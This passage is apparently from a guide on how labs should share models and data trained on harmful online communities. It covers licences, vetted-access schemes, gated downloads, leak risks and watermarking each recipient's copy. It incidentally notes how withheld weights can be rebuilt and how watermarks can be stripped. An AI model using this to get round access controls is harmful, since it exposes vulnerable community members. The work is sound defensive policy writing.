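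De Kock and colleagues control access tightly, but approved researchers receive a user ID, a thread ID and a date with each post. A recipient could use the user IDs to gather all of one member's posts, typically 25 on the Incels forum, and perhaps work out who that person is. If a lab replaced the user IDs with random codes, recipients could no longer look up a member by ID, but they could still group that member's posts. Removing the user IDs altogether would protect members better, but researchers could no longer follow how individuals change over time.

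Invented posts can partly replace real ones. Calabrese and colleagues replaced 75% of their real training posts with invented posts from U-PLEAD. Scores fell by less than 2 points for classifiers that first mark the parts of a post, such as the target and the threat, and by about 12 points for ordinary classifiers. When trained only on invented posts, the classifiers that mark parts lost nearly 30 points. A lab could therefore share a large invented set widely and a small real set under stricter terms. This would protect community members' privacy, but people could still repost the invented abuse.

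A lab can also share a classifier trained on posts that the lab must keep private. Zhang and colleagues used posts that expose or threaten to expose personal details in their experiments, but left them out of the public dataset to protect the victims. In a tiny sample of 13 such posts in Swahili, one of their classifiers missed 4, while the best existing model missed 8. Still, a classifier with this ability is more useful to a moderator than the posts are, and much less dangerous to the people in them.

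### When the other parts are public

Withholding a component protects people only to the extent that it is hard to rebuild from what is public. Graham and colleagues withheld only their fine-tuned weights, so anyone able to fine-tune the same base model can easily repeat the training. They couldn't have published most of the weights, because they trained GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service, which does not hand over weights. They acknowledged that some risk remained but judged the research benefit to be larger. That judgment seems right, because the data is meant to show that harmless-looking text can shift a model's politics, and others need the text to check the claim.

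A community's posts are the most important component to control, and the harder they are to collect, the more control matters. A ready-made copy saves a misuser about two of the three days needed to build a generator, and if the forum has closed, building one may be impossible without such a copy.

The training code is usually the least important thing to withhold, because it is easy to replace. Withholding it mostly inconveniences honest researchers, who need it to check exactly what the lab did. The exception is a script that collects posts from a particular forum, which saves someone planning misuse more time than the training script does.

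Data released by one lab can weaken another lab's access controls. Releasing the HateBERT model carried little risk because it is an encoder that can barely generate text. But its training comments were also released, so if a second lab trained a generator on them, keeping that model's weights private would offer very little protection. Before choosing release terms, a lab should look for earlier datasets that cover the community its model was trained on.

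Model weights can leak memorised posts, so a lab that has promised members or an ethics board to keep the posts private should treat releasing the weights as partly releasing the posts.

### Licences that forbid harmful uses

A behavioural-use licence allows people to copy and change a model but forbids certain uses. Contractor and colleagues argued for such licences in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2022), and the language model BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion were released under versions of them that year. Anyone who shares a modified copy must pass on the restrictions. For a model that generates pro-eating-disorder text, a lab might forbid opening it to the public or using it to contact people with eating disorders or diagnose anyone.

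Enforcing the licence is difficult. The lab has to discover the misuse, which may take place in private chats, and then identify a person who may be anonymous and in another country. Its legal claim would normally rest on copyright, but courts have not settled whether copyright covers weights, since an automatic process produces them. If it doesn't, the licence is at most a contract with the people who accepted it, and would not bind someone who got the file from a friend without accepting the terms. Even a lab that won in court might receive little money, because it had been giving the model away and had lost no sales.

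Licence restrictions are more useful against companies and institutions, whose lawyers read licences. They also give a hosting site grounds to remove a copy, as with the Xi Jinping voice model. A determined forum member will ignore them, so a lab should not treat a licence as a substitute for controlling access.

The wording of a licence can also put off legitimate users. If it forbids generating "harmful content", a clinician who has the model write pro-anorexia posts to test a filter violates the licence. A ban on sending generated posts to people who have not agreed to take part in a study would be clearer and would have covered what Kilcher's bots did.

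### Extra conditions on a Creative Commons licence

Zhang and colleagues released ALTO under CC BY, a Creative Commons licence that lets people use and share a work for any purpose if they credit its makers. They also require users to agree to the intended use before downloading, and they "strictly prohibit" training harmful generative models on the data. These restrictions are hard to reconcile with a licence that allows any use.

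Under the current CC BY licence, people who receive a work can't add terms that restrict what later recipients may do with it. The owner can still make a separate agreement with someone, although Creative Commons objects to the use of its name for a licence with added restrictions. The ban on harmful generators may therefore be a separate promise that binds the person who clicks "agree", though a court might find that it contradicts the licence.

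The ban almost certainly does not bind people who get the dataset from the first user. CC BY allows that user to repost the dataset elsewhere, and everyone who downloads the copy gets the same broad permission directly from the owner, without having seen or agreed to the ban. The owner can't withdraw this permission later, because the licence is irrevocable.

Calabrese and colleagues chose a stricter licence for U-PLEAD, CC BY-NC-SA, which forbids commercial use and requires anyone who shares an adapted version to do so on the same terms. Neither condition has much to do with harm, since someone running a hateful chatbot for free could comply with both, while a company trying to improve its moderation might not. The licence also lets an approved applicant repost the whole dataset, unless the declaration of intent rules this out.

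A lab can solve the problem by using Creative Commons licences only for material it is happy for anyone to have, such as labelling instructions and documentation, and covering everything else with one agreement that forbids sharing. De Kock and colleagues' memorandum of understanding is closer to this approach.

A licence also covers only what the lab owns. Members usually hold the copyright in their own posts, so a lab can license its labels and its selection of posts but not the posts themselves. A recipient who republishes the posts could still face a complaint from a member.

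### What the base model and the source site require

The makers of a community-tuned model also have to follow the terms of the base model. Chu and colleagues used Llama 3, and Meta's licence for it allows modified versions, but anyone who distributes one must include the licence, display "Built with Meta Llama 3" and begin the model's name with "Llama 3". Users must also follow an acceptable-use policy, which forbids using the model to promote or assist self-harm, explicitly including eating disorders.

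Llama's use policy probably allows research on a pro-eating-disorder community, because studying the community does not promote it. But someone who offered the public a pro-anorexia chatbot built on Llama would very likely break the policy, and a lab that had published the weights without restriction would have trouble claiming it hadn't expected such use. The policy therefore already restricts how people may use a generator built on Llama, although Meta is no better able than the lab to enforce it against an anonymous user.

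A base model under the Apache 2.0 licence, such as Qwen3 32B, has no such policy. The licence lets developers set their own terms for their changes, including stricter ones. A lab that plans to write its own agreement may find this simpler. It is debatable whether a base model's licence also covers an adapter, which contains only the changes, so it is safer to assume that it does.

Added training data, such as the Alpaca examples in Chu and colleagues' models, can bring restrictions too. Stanford University released Alpaca for non-commercial use and asked that models trained on it be used only for research. A lab that trains on Alpaca and then releases the weights under a permissive licence would be offering users broader permissions than it had received.

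Websites set terms for the use of their posts. Under the NeurIPS checklist that Fillies and colleagues completed, authors who scrape a website should state its copyright and terms of service, and include licence information with anything they release. Fillies and colleagues wrote their own sentences, so they had no website terms to state.

X, formerly Twitter, is one of the stricter sources. Its developer rules have long favoured sharing tweets' ID numbers over their text. Other researchers then use the IDs to retrieve the tweets, except any that users have deleted. This respects users' decisions to delete their tweets, but X has charged for most access since 2023, so repeating a large study can be expensive. In 2025 X also barred developers from using its posts to train foundation models. It is unclear whether a small fine-tuned model counts as one.

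X's terms also forbid scraping without permission. Zhang and colleagues collected posts by searching X by hand while a browser script saved the results, and a lab considering this method should get legal advice first. In the European Union, research organisations have a right to copy material for analysis if they can lawfully read it, and a website's terms cannot override that right. But the right does not extend to publishing the posts afterwards.

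### A worked decision

Suppose a university lab has fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 10,000 posts from a public pro-eating-disorder forum, to study how members respond to offers of help. It has also trained an encoder to recognise pro-eating-disorder content, using the same posts mixed with ordinary ones. The test results and user numbers in this example are invented.

In the lab's tests, 2% of the generator's posts are close copies of members' posts. Clinicians judge that 30% of its answers to questions about food are dangerous, compared with 8% of the base model's. The lab searches hosting sites and finds no similar generator to download. It asks colleagues in the field what they would need, and estimates that 40 researchers would use the generator in the first year. Of these, 25 would want to see examples of what it writes, 12 would want to ask it new questions, and 3 would want to examine its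 internal workings.

An open download would serve all 40 researchers, but it might also add 28 potential misusers, the number from the earlier example of a pro-anorexia chatbot. The lab can serve the same 40 by publishing some examples, hosting the model and setting up a small secure environment. Publishing the weights would mainly add convenience, which doesn't justify adding 28 people who might offer the model to vulnerable strangers.

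Hosting is affordable if the server runs only when someone has booked it. If the 12 researchers with new questions use 15 hours each, and the 3 who need the weights use 40 hours each, the total is 300 hours. At $2.95 an hour for an H100, that costs $885. Running the server all year would cost about $25,800. If the server runs only when booked, staff time would cost more than the GPU, and the lab should budget for it before promising access.

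The lab also has to make it harder to train an imitation of the model on posts generated through the server, so it limits each researcher to 200 free-form posts a week. It exempts short answers to fixed questionnaires, which are little use for training an imitation. Without the exemption, repeating the questionnaire from Chu and colleagues' study would take nearly three weeks, since asking 11 questions 50 times each requires 550 answers.

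The classifier needs a separate release decision. De Kock and colleagues call for different models for generating text and for monitoring radical content and hate speech, which lets a lab share one more widely than the other. This lab chose an encoder as its classifier for that reason. A classifier built on Llama, like Chu and colleagues', would need the same release terms as the generator.

Platforms, clinics and other researchers have the best reason to use the classifier, and some platforms need the weights. To guard against profiling and evasion, the lab approves each download and has recipients agree not to take action against anyone unless a person has reviewed the posts. Chu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues also want human moderators involved. The lab would approve a platform that wants to flag posts for its moderators, but refuse a school that wants to screen its pupils.

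| Component | Terms | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forum posts | Signed agreement, with user IDs replaced by random codes | Anyone who has them can build the generator |
| Generator weights and adapter | Secure environment | Only three researchers need them |
| Generator's answers | Hosted, in booked sessions, with a weekly limit | Allows new questions without giving out a copy |
| Generated posts | 300 published, after removing close copies and dangerous advice | Lets readers judge the imitation |
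| Testing and training code | Public | Easy to rewrite, and useful for checking the work |
| Script for collecting posts | Signed agreement | Saves a misuser more time than the rest of the code |
| Classifier weights | Manual gate, with an agreement on use | Some platforms have to run it themselves |
| Classifier scores | Hosted, with a daily limit | Enough for volunteer moderators of small forums |

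The lab sets strict terms for the posts, even though the classifier's users might want access to them. Both models were trained on these posts, so the terms have to suit the generator, which is the more dangerous model. If the lab published the posts to help people improve the classifier, it would also give them most of what they need to build the generator.

If a similar generator were already easy to download, publishing this one would add little misuse, but the lab would still have to deal with the 2% of close copies, perhaps by removing duplicates and retraining. If clinicians found the generator no more dangerous than its base model, a manual gate might be enough for the weights. If the forum had been private, the lab should keep the posts to itself, publish no generated text and host the generator only for researchers whose projects an ethics board has approved.

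The lab could loosen the classifier's terms sooner, because the coded language it was trained on goes out of date, making it less useful for testing new posts against current filters. After a year, the lab could publish the old version for researchers who want a fixed point of comparison and keep access to the updated one restricted. The old version would still need to pass the same privacy tests and be poor at identifying individuals.

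## Running a vetted-access scheme

A lab that shares its posts, classifier or generator only with approved people needs someone to read the applications, check who sent them and reply within a reasonable time. Medical researchers have done this with patient records for years, and European regulators began doing it with social media data in 2025. Both groups have procedures worth copying, but they have also kept legitimate researchers waiting for weeks or months.

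### Who can apply

Oakden-Rayner recommended the hospital database MIMIC as a model for GPT-4chan. MIMIC's scheme is fairly simple, with two separate checks described in *What is credentialing?* from PhysioNet, the website that hosts the database. For credentialing, PhysioNet staff review information about the applicant and the research to confirm a legitimate interest in the data. For training, the applicant completes an online course on research with people's data. The modules listed on PhysioNet's *MIMIC-IV v2.0* training page include privacy, research with children and conflicts of interest. Researchers at any university can take the course free by registering as MIT affiliates, and this registration also lets PhysioNet check the result with the course provider.

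According to MIMIC's access page, students and postdoctoral researchers can apply but must give a supervisor as a reference. Anyone who isn't listed on their organisation's website also needs a reference, and applicants can't name themselves as their own reference.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has stricter rules for the medical repositories it funds. Under NIH's *Controlled-Access Data Repository Guidebook* (2025), only permanent staff at about the level of a professor or senior researcher can apply. They must use a work email address, and repositories must reject requests sent from addresses on services such as Gmail. A different person, with authority to sign for the institution, must confirm that the applicant works there and meets the conditions.

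A lab with a harmful generator should copy NIH's requirement that an institutional signing official also sign the application. A university email address proves very little, since every undergraduate has one, but a signing official commits the institution and gives the lab someone to call if something goes wrong. NIH's ban on applications from trainees is less useful here, because doctoral students often do the detailed work on online communities and a supervisor can sign alongside them.

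### Judging the purpose

NIH requires every applicant to describe the project's objectives, study design and analysis plan, and to explain how the work complies with any limits on the data. Collaborators at other institutions file their own requests with an identical title and description, so reviewers can see that the requests belong to one project.

A detailed purpose is hard to invent without knowledge of the field, and it gives reviewers something to check. They learn almost nothing from "to study online hate." If an applicant instead wants 500 generated posts to find out whether a particular filter misses incel slang, reviewers can compare that plan with the applicant's earlier work and see that the applicant doesn't need the model's weights. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, which handles many requests for platform data, applies a similar test. Its *Vetted Researcher Data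 Access* guidance requires researchers to consider first whether public data would be enough.

The people who built the model shouldn't judge applications alone, because they have a reason to refuse rivals and anyone who wants to check their results. NIH uses standing data access committees, and a repository without one can use another repository's. A small lab could ask two people who did not work on the model to review applications, such as a member of the university's ethics board and a clinician or an extremism specialist.

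### What the agreement needs

The data use agreement for MIMIC is a good starting point, since it has only ten short clauses. Users promise PhysioNet not to try to identify anyone, not to share their access, to keep the data secure, and to use it only for lawful scientific research. If they publish results, they must also publish their code. Either side can end the agreement at any time, but the user's duties continue afterwards.

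Hospital records can't write new posts, so an agreement for a community-tuned model needs more.

| Clause | What the recipient promises | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No redistribution | To give the files to nobody else, including colleagues who have not applied | The lab can't check or warn people it doesn't know about |
| Derived models | To treat any compressed, merged or retrained version as covered | A copy under a new name can do the same harm |
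| No public deployment | To run no public demo and post no output to real forums | A chat page gives the model to people who could not run it themselves |
| No identification | To make no attempt to find or contact community members | One distinctive sentence may lead to an account |
| Storage | To keep the files on encrypted machines that the institution controls | A stolen laptop would release everything at once |
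| Deletion | To destroy every copy when the project ends, including backups | Forgotten copies outlast the staff who knew the rules |
| Publication of outputs | To check quoted posts for close copies and leave out usable advice on self-harm or violence | A paper reaches people whom the lab would have refused |
| Staff welfare | To warn staff about the material, limit their exposure and let them decline the work | Repeated reading of hateful posts can cause psychological harm |

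The second clause has a close precedent in PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024), which advise researchers to treat any model derived from MIMIC as sensitive and to share it only on PhysioNet, under the same agreement as the original data.

The storage clause should also cover commercial AI services. PhysioNet lets users analyse restricted data with language models on their own machines, but allows outside services only if they retain none of the data. Under the same rule, a recipient could not paste members' posts into an ordinary chatbot account.

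The lab could easily use the publication clause to block or delay a critical paper, so the clause should list the risks that justify an objection and set a short deadline for raising them. PhysioNet also bars users from publishing individual patient notes without consent and suggests invented examples instead. Invented examples would suit a paper on forum posts too.

PhysioNet's agreement has no clause on staff welfare. Labs that share hateful material should add one to their own agreements, because the recipient's research assistants probably had no part in the decision to request the material.

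### Delivery, renewal and breaches

The lab should send files only after both the applicant and the institution have signed, through a personal link that expires. If researchers will work in a secure environment instead, the lab can borrow a specification from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which governs how large platforms share data with researchers. The specification requires the operator to guard against unauthorised copying, give each user an individual login, limit users to approved material and keep logs for auditing. The operator must also supply enough computing power for the project, because an approved researcher could otherwise be given a machine too slow to run the model.

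NIH grants access for at most 12 months at a time. To renew, the applicant and signing official prove their identities again and report any publications, progress and violations. If a researcher changes jobs, the old institution must make sure the project closes first, and the new one must submit a new application. The Cancer Imaging Archive's *Restricted License Agreement for Requested Data* (2022), a draft licence for a collection of medical scans, was looser, allowing access until the project ended or three years had passed, whichever came first. Yearly renewal makes more sense for a generator, because the lab needs to know who still has a copy.

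Both schemes require users to destroy their data when a project ends, except for anything the law requires them to keep. The archive also let users keep one copy for checking published results. A lab cannot verify deletion on someone else's computer, but a signed certificate at least makes a named person responsible for the deletion.

NIH requires users to report a leak or any other violation within 24 hours and send a detailed account within three business days. NIH can immediately cut off an institution from all of its controlled datasets, which is a serious penalty for a medical school. A lab with one model has much less leverage. It can withdraw access, complain to the institution and ask hosting sites to remove copies. It can also give those sites the file's checksum, but this finds only exact copies because compressing the model changes the checksum. If the leaked files contain personal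 data covered by the GDPR, the organisation responsible for the data normally has 72 hours to tell the data protection authority.

### What a Hugging Face gate does

Many researchers use Hugging Face's gates to control access. According to Hugging Face's *Gated datasets*, however, a gate approves requests automatically unless the owner changes the setting. By default, a visitor only has to log in and agree to share a username and email address to get the files immediately.

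With manual approval, the owner accepts or rejects each request. The owner can add questions about employer, country and intended use, but Hugging Face leaves the judgement to the owner. A rejected user can't apply again, so one badly written answer could exclude a legitimate researcher unless the owner reverses the decision.

Access goes to individual accounts, not organisations, so a lab that wants a university to accept responsibility needs a separate signed agreement and should approve the account only after receiving it. The owner can remove someone at any time without notice, but this stops new downloads and doesn't affect files the person has already downloaded. The documentation doesn't mention an expiry date for access, so someone at the lab has to track renewals. The owner can download a list of users with their email addresses.

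Some owners ask for stronger evidence, such as proof of ethics training. One gated medical model on Hugging Face follows PhysioNet's process, requiring applicants to accept a health-data licence and provide a link that verifies their ethics-course certificate. A gated dataset there asks for the same certificate. A lab that studies harmful communities could also ask for it, though the course does not cover extremist material or generated text.

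Organisations that pay for Hugging Face's enterprise service can put several models and datasets behind one access request. Under the rules in *Gating Group Collections*, approval for one item gives access to the whole collection, including anything the owner adds later. If a lab put its classifier in such a collection and later added its generator, everyone approved to use the classifier would also get access to the generator.

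### Access to platform data in the European Union

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request unpublished data from the largest online platforms and search engines. The researchers must use it to study "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or threats to elections. This is one of the few schemes in which the organisation that holds the data doesn't decide who gets it, though the law does not cover a university's own model.

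Under European Commission rules, researchers apply through an online portal. They must prove that they belong to a research organisation, declare that they are independent of relevant commercial interests and disclose their funding. They must also justify the data they want, explain how they will protect it and promise to publish their results free of charge. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base has 80 working days to decide, and can take longer if it gives reasons. If it approves the application, it sends the platform a formal request that sets the terms of access. The platform can ask for changes, and if it disputes the regulator's answer, mediation can add up to 65 working days.

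Much of this work falls on Ireland. In 2025 it was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025).

*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) gives an unusually frank account of a refused application for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team applied on October 28, 2025, the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator refused on February 19, 2026, because the application failed five of seven criteria. All three members worked at Dutch universities, and two had taken part in a pilot of the scheme, but the team had not proved that they were researchers because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority.

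Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame and think that such sensitive data justifies a heavy burden of proof. The team had prepared its application like a grant proposal, but they now regard an application as a legal procedure that needs a university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start.

The scheme has been slow to produce data. By May 19, 2026, regulators had received 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). After the Irish regulator published guidance in February 2026, the law firm Matheson reported that the regulator had not yet used its power to request data for anyone.

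The scheme is becoming more relevant to research on harmful communities. The Commission added Reddit to the list of large platforms in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), although the Incels and Stormfront forums are far too small to qualify. Goanta and Iamnitchi warn that researchers will be unable to share Article 40 data outside their team. The same restriction would probably apply to a model trained on that data, so a lab should settle the question with the regulator before training one.

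Platforms also run their own secure environments. Meta gives approved researchers an online workspace where they can run code on its data. Meta's *Download machine learning models* page says they can load outside models from an approved list, or request another by sending Meta a link and explaining how the model fits their approved research. Meta considers only text models from Hugging Face with an open-source licence, and makes each one it approves available to every researcher on the platform.

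These rules make it hard for a lab to let others test its restricted classifier on Facebook posts. A custom agreement that forbids sharing would not be an open-source licence. Even if Meta made an exception, people the lab had not vetted could use the classifier. The lab would have to publish the classifier openly or negotiate a separate arrangement.

### Delays, refusals and unanswered emails

Many authors offer their data "on request" and give only an email address. In the largest test of such offers, *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022) requested the data behind 1,792 biomedical papers whose authors had said they were willing to share. About 14% replied and 7% sent the data. Some may have had good reasons to refuse, and releasing a language model differs from sharing a clinical dataset, but an offer to share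 on request is a poor substitute for a release plan when 93% of such requests fail.

A staffed scheme is more reliable, though a surge of applications can overwhelm it. In December 2020, PhysioNet stopped taking new applications for more than two weeks to clear a backlog (PhysioNet, 2020). It later warned of waits of up to 45 days (PhysioNet, 2022). It now advertises one to two weeks, including time spent waiting for references to reply.

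The Cancer Imaging Archive, which Oakden-Rayner also recommended in KCramer's discussion of GPT-4chan, shows how rule changes can interrupt access. Under its *Data Usage Policy*, scans that could be used to reconstruct a face moved from an open licence to restricted access in January 2022. By December 2025, new NIH rules had made at least one restricted set of head and neck images temporarily unavailable. The Cancer Imaging Archive (2025) also announced that it no longer hosted restricted data directly. In May 2026, The Cancer Imaging Archive (2026) was still rebuilding its systems to fit the new policy, and researchers in the middle of a study could do little except wait.

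Refused applicants may have nowhere to appeal. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, hallowheart describes being refused access to a Meta image model on Hugging Face despite an academic purpose and an affiliation with Harbin Institute of Technology. hallowheart posted publicly to ask whether more information would help. This is one person's account and omits Meta's reason, but a short explanation from Meta would have made the post unnecessary.

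Suppose a lab expects 30 applications a year, and each takes a total of six hours of staff time from two reviewers and an administrator. That comes to 180 hours a year, or $6,660 at the $37 an hour used earlier. Computing for the hosted generator in the worked example cost $885. If the lab can't afford the staff, it should restrict fewer components rather than leave applications unanswered.

### Leaks and marked copies

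The best-known leak of restricted weights involved Meta's first LLaMA model. Meta announced the model on February 24, 2023, and offered the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, someone posted a link on 4chan that let anyone download them. Meta had some copies taken down but could not stop the weights from spreading. It kept approving researchers and defended restricted release as a balance between openness and responsibility.

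The chance of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a year (an invented figure), a lab with 3 recipients has about a 3% chance of a leak and a lab with 30 has about 26%. This is a strong reason to keep a generator in a secure environment when only a few people need its weights.

A lab can also mark each copy so that a leaked one can be traced to its recipient. For example, it could pick 40 unusual prompts and train every copy to answer each of them in one of two harmless ways, with a different random pattern for each recipient. Suppose a copy turns up online and 34 of its 40 answers match one recipient's pattern. An unrelated copy would match about 20 by chance, and would match 34 or more about once in 240,000 times. Adapters are small and quick to train, so making one for each recipient is practical.

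A watermark unique to each recipient's copy of the weights can show which copy leaked, but not who leaked it, since the recipient may have been careless or the victim of a theft. It can't block a leak or recover the file. Further training can weaken the watermark, and two recipients who compare their weights may find the differences and remove them. After a Mistral model leaked in January 2024, the company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said the copy was watermarked and blamed an employee of an early customer, but he did not say whether the watermark had led Mistral to that employee. Watermarking probably helps mainly by deterring leaks, which works only if the lab tells recipients about it.

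### People the schemes leave out

Vetting is easiest to pass for someone with a permanent job at a rich university. Kilcher worked alone and would not have qualified under NIH's rules or Article 40's. Many journalists would not qualify either, even though reporters at 404 Media uncovered several of the abuses described earlier. A researcher at a poorly funded college may be eligible but have no data protection officer or lawyer to help with the application.

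An applicant's nationality can also matter. NIH (2025) wrote its latest standards partly to comply with an executive order on keeping Americans' sensitive data from "countries of concern", which include China, Russia and Iran. Such a rule is less justified for posts from a public forum, so a lab that copies NIH's procedure should not automatically include it.

These exclusions can also weaken the research, because established academics may miss problems that a former community member or an investigative reporter would notice. But an independent applicant has no employer to discipline them, so the lab takes a greater risk by sending them files.

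The EU partly deals with this by offering two routes to platform data. Researchers at non-profit groups do not need vetted status to ask platforms for publicly accessible data, according to *Researchers’ access to data*, guidance from Romania's communications regulator, ANCOM. They must still disclose their funding, protect personal data and be independent of commercial interests (European Commission, 2025). A lab could similarly let people without an institution query a hosted model, since it can cut off that access at any time, and reserve the weights for applicants who have an institution.

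A shared review body would help both applicants and small labs. Several universities could fund one committee, which would check each researcher once and refer approved applicants to the labs. NIH already lets repositories share committees, and some Hugging Face pages accept PhysioNet's training certificate, which avoids some repeated work. But one mistaken refusal would shut someone out of every participating lab's models, so a shared committee would need an appeals process with different reviewers. It should also let applicants who work alone apply with a sponsor, such as a university or established charity.

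Publishing access decisions would make unfair treatment easier to spot. NIH's standard terms allow a repository to post the names of approved users, their institutions and their projects. For work on violent extremists, naming approved users could expose them to harassment, so a lab might leave out names and publish each user's institution and purpose, along with the number of refusals and the reasons for them.

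### When the project ends

Access schemes need continued funding. Clifford (2026), in *From PhysioNet to Foundation Models*, credits an NIH grant with supporting the work, and companies such as Google and Amazon Web Services helped fund PhysioNet's research competitions. A lab with a three-year grant has nothing comparable. Its doctoral students will graduate, and the email address in the paper may stop working.

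Large companies also end access when their priorities change. X withdrew its free data service for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Researchers who depended on those services had no right to continued access.

Before opening a scheme, the lab should find a successor, such as a university data archive, and agree who will pay for storage and review. It should use a shared mailbox that other staff can take over. If no archive will accept the generator, the lab can set a closing date, warn users several months ahead and then delete the weights. It can keep the training code and test results public so another team with a good reason could rebuild the model.

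### Checking a claim of controlled access

A one-line promise leaves most of these questions unanswered. In a footnote, de Kock and colleagues offer their models and datasets to "verified researchers upon request", but don't explain how researchers get verified. Zhu and colleagues give much more detail for BioDisclose, their set of dangerous biomedical prompts, but say only that they "may" provide the restricted material. The checklist below uses their policy as an example. Readers with a genuine need can also test a scheme by applying.

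| Question | What a good scheme has | BioDisclose |
|---|---|---|
| Can people get the same files elsewhere? | No copy in a public repository or behind an automatic gate | Public versions omit the dangerous details |
| Who can apply? | Clear criteria and a route for people outside universities | Applicants give their affiliation; no criteria |
| What must they submit? | A specific purpose and proof of identity | Purpose, intended use and data handling plan; no identity check |
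| Who decides? | At least one person who did not build the resource | No one named |
| How long does a decision take? | A deadline, reasons for refusal and an appeal | No deadline or appeal |
| What must users promise? | An agreement that anyone can read before applying | No redistribution, no use to enhance capabilities, no sensitive content in publications |
| What happens after approval? | Renewal, deletion and a breach procedure | No procedure |
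| Who will run it in five years? | A named institution with money for the work | No one named |
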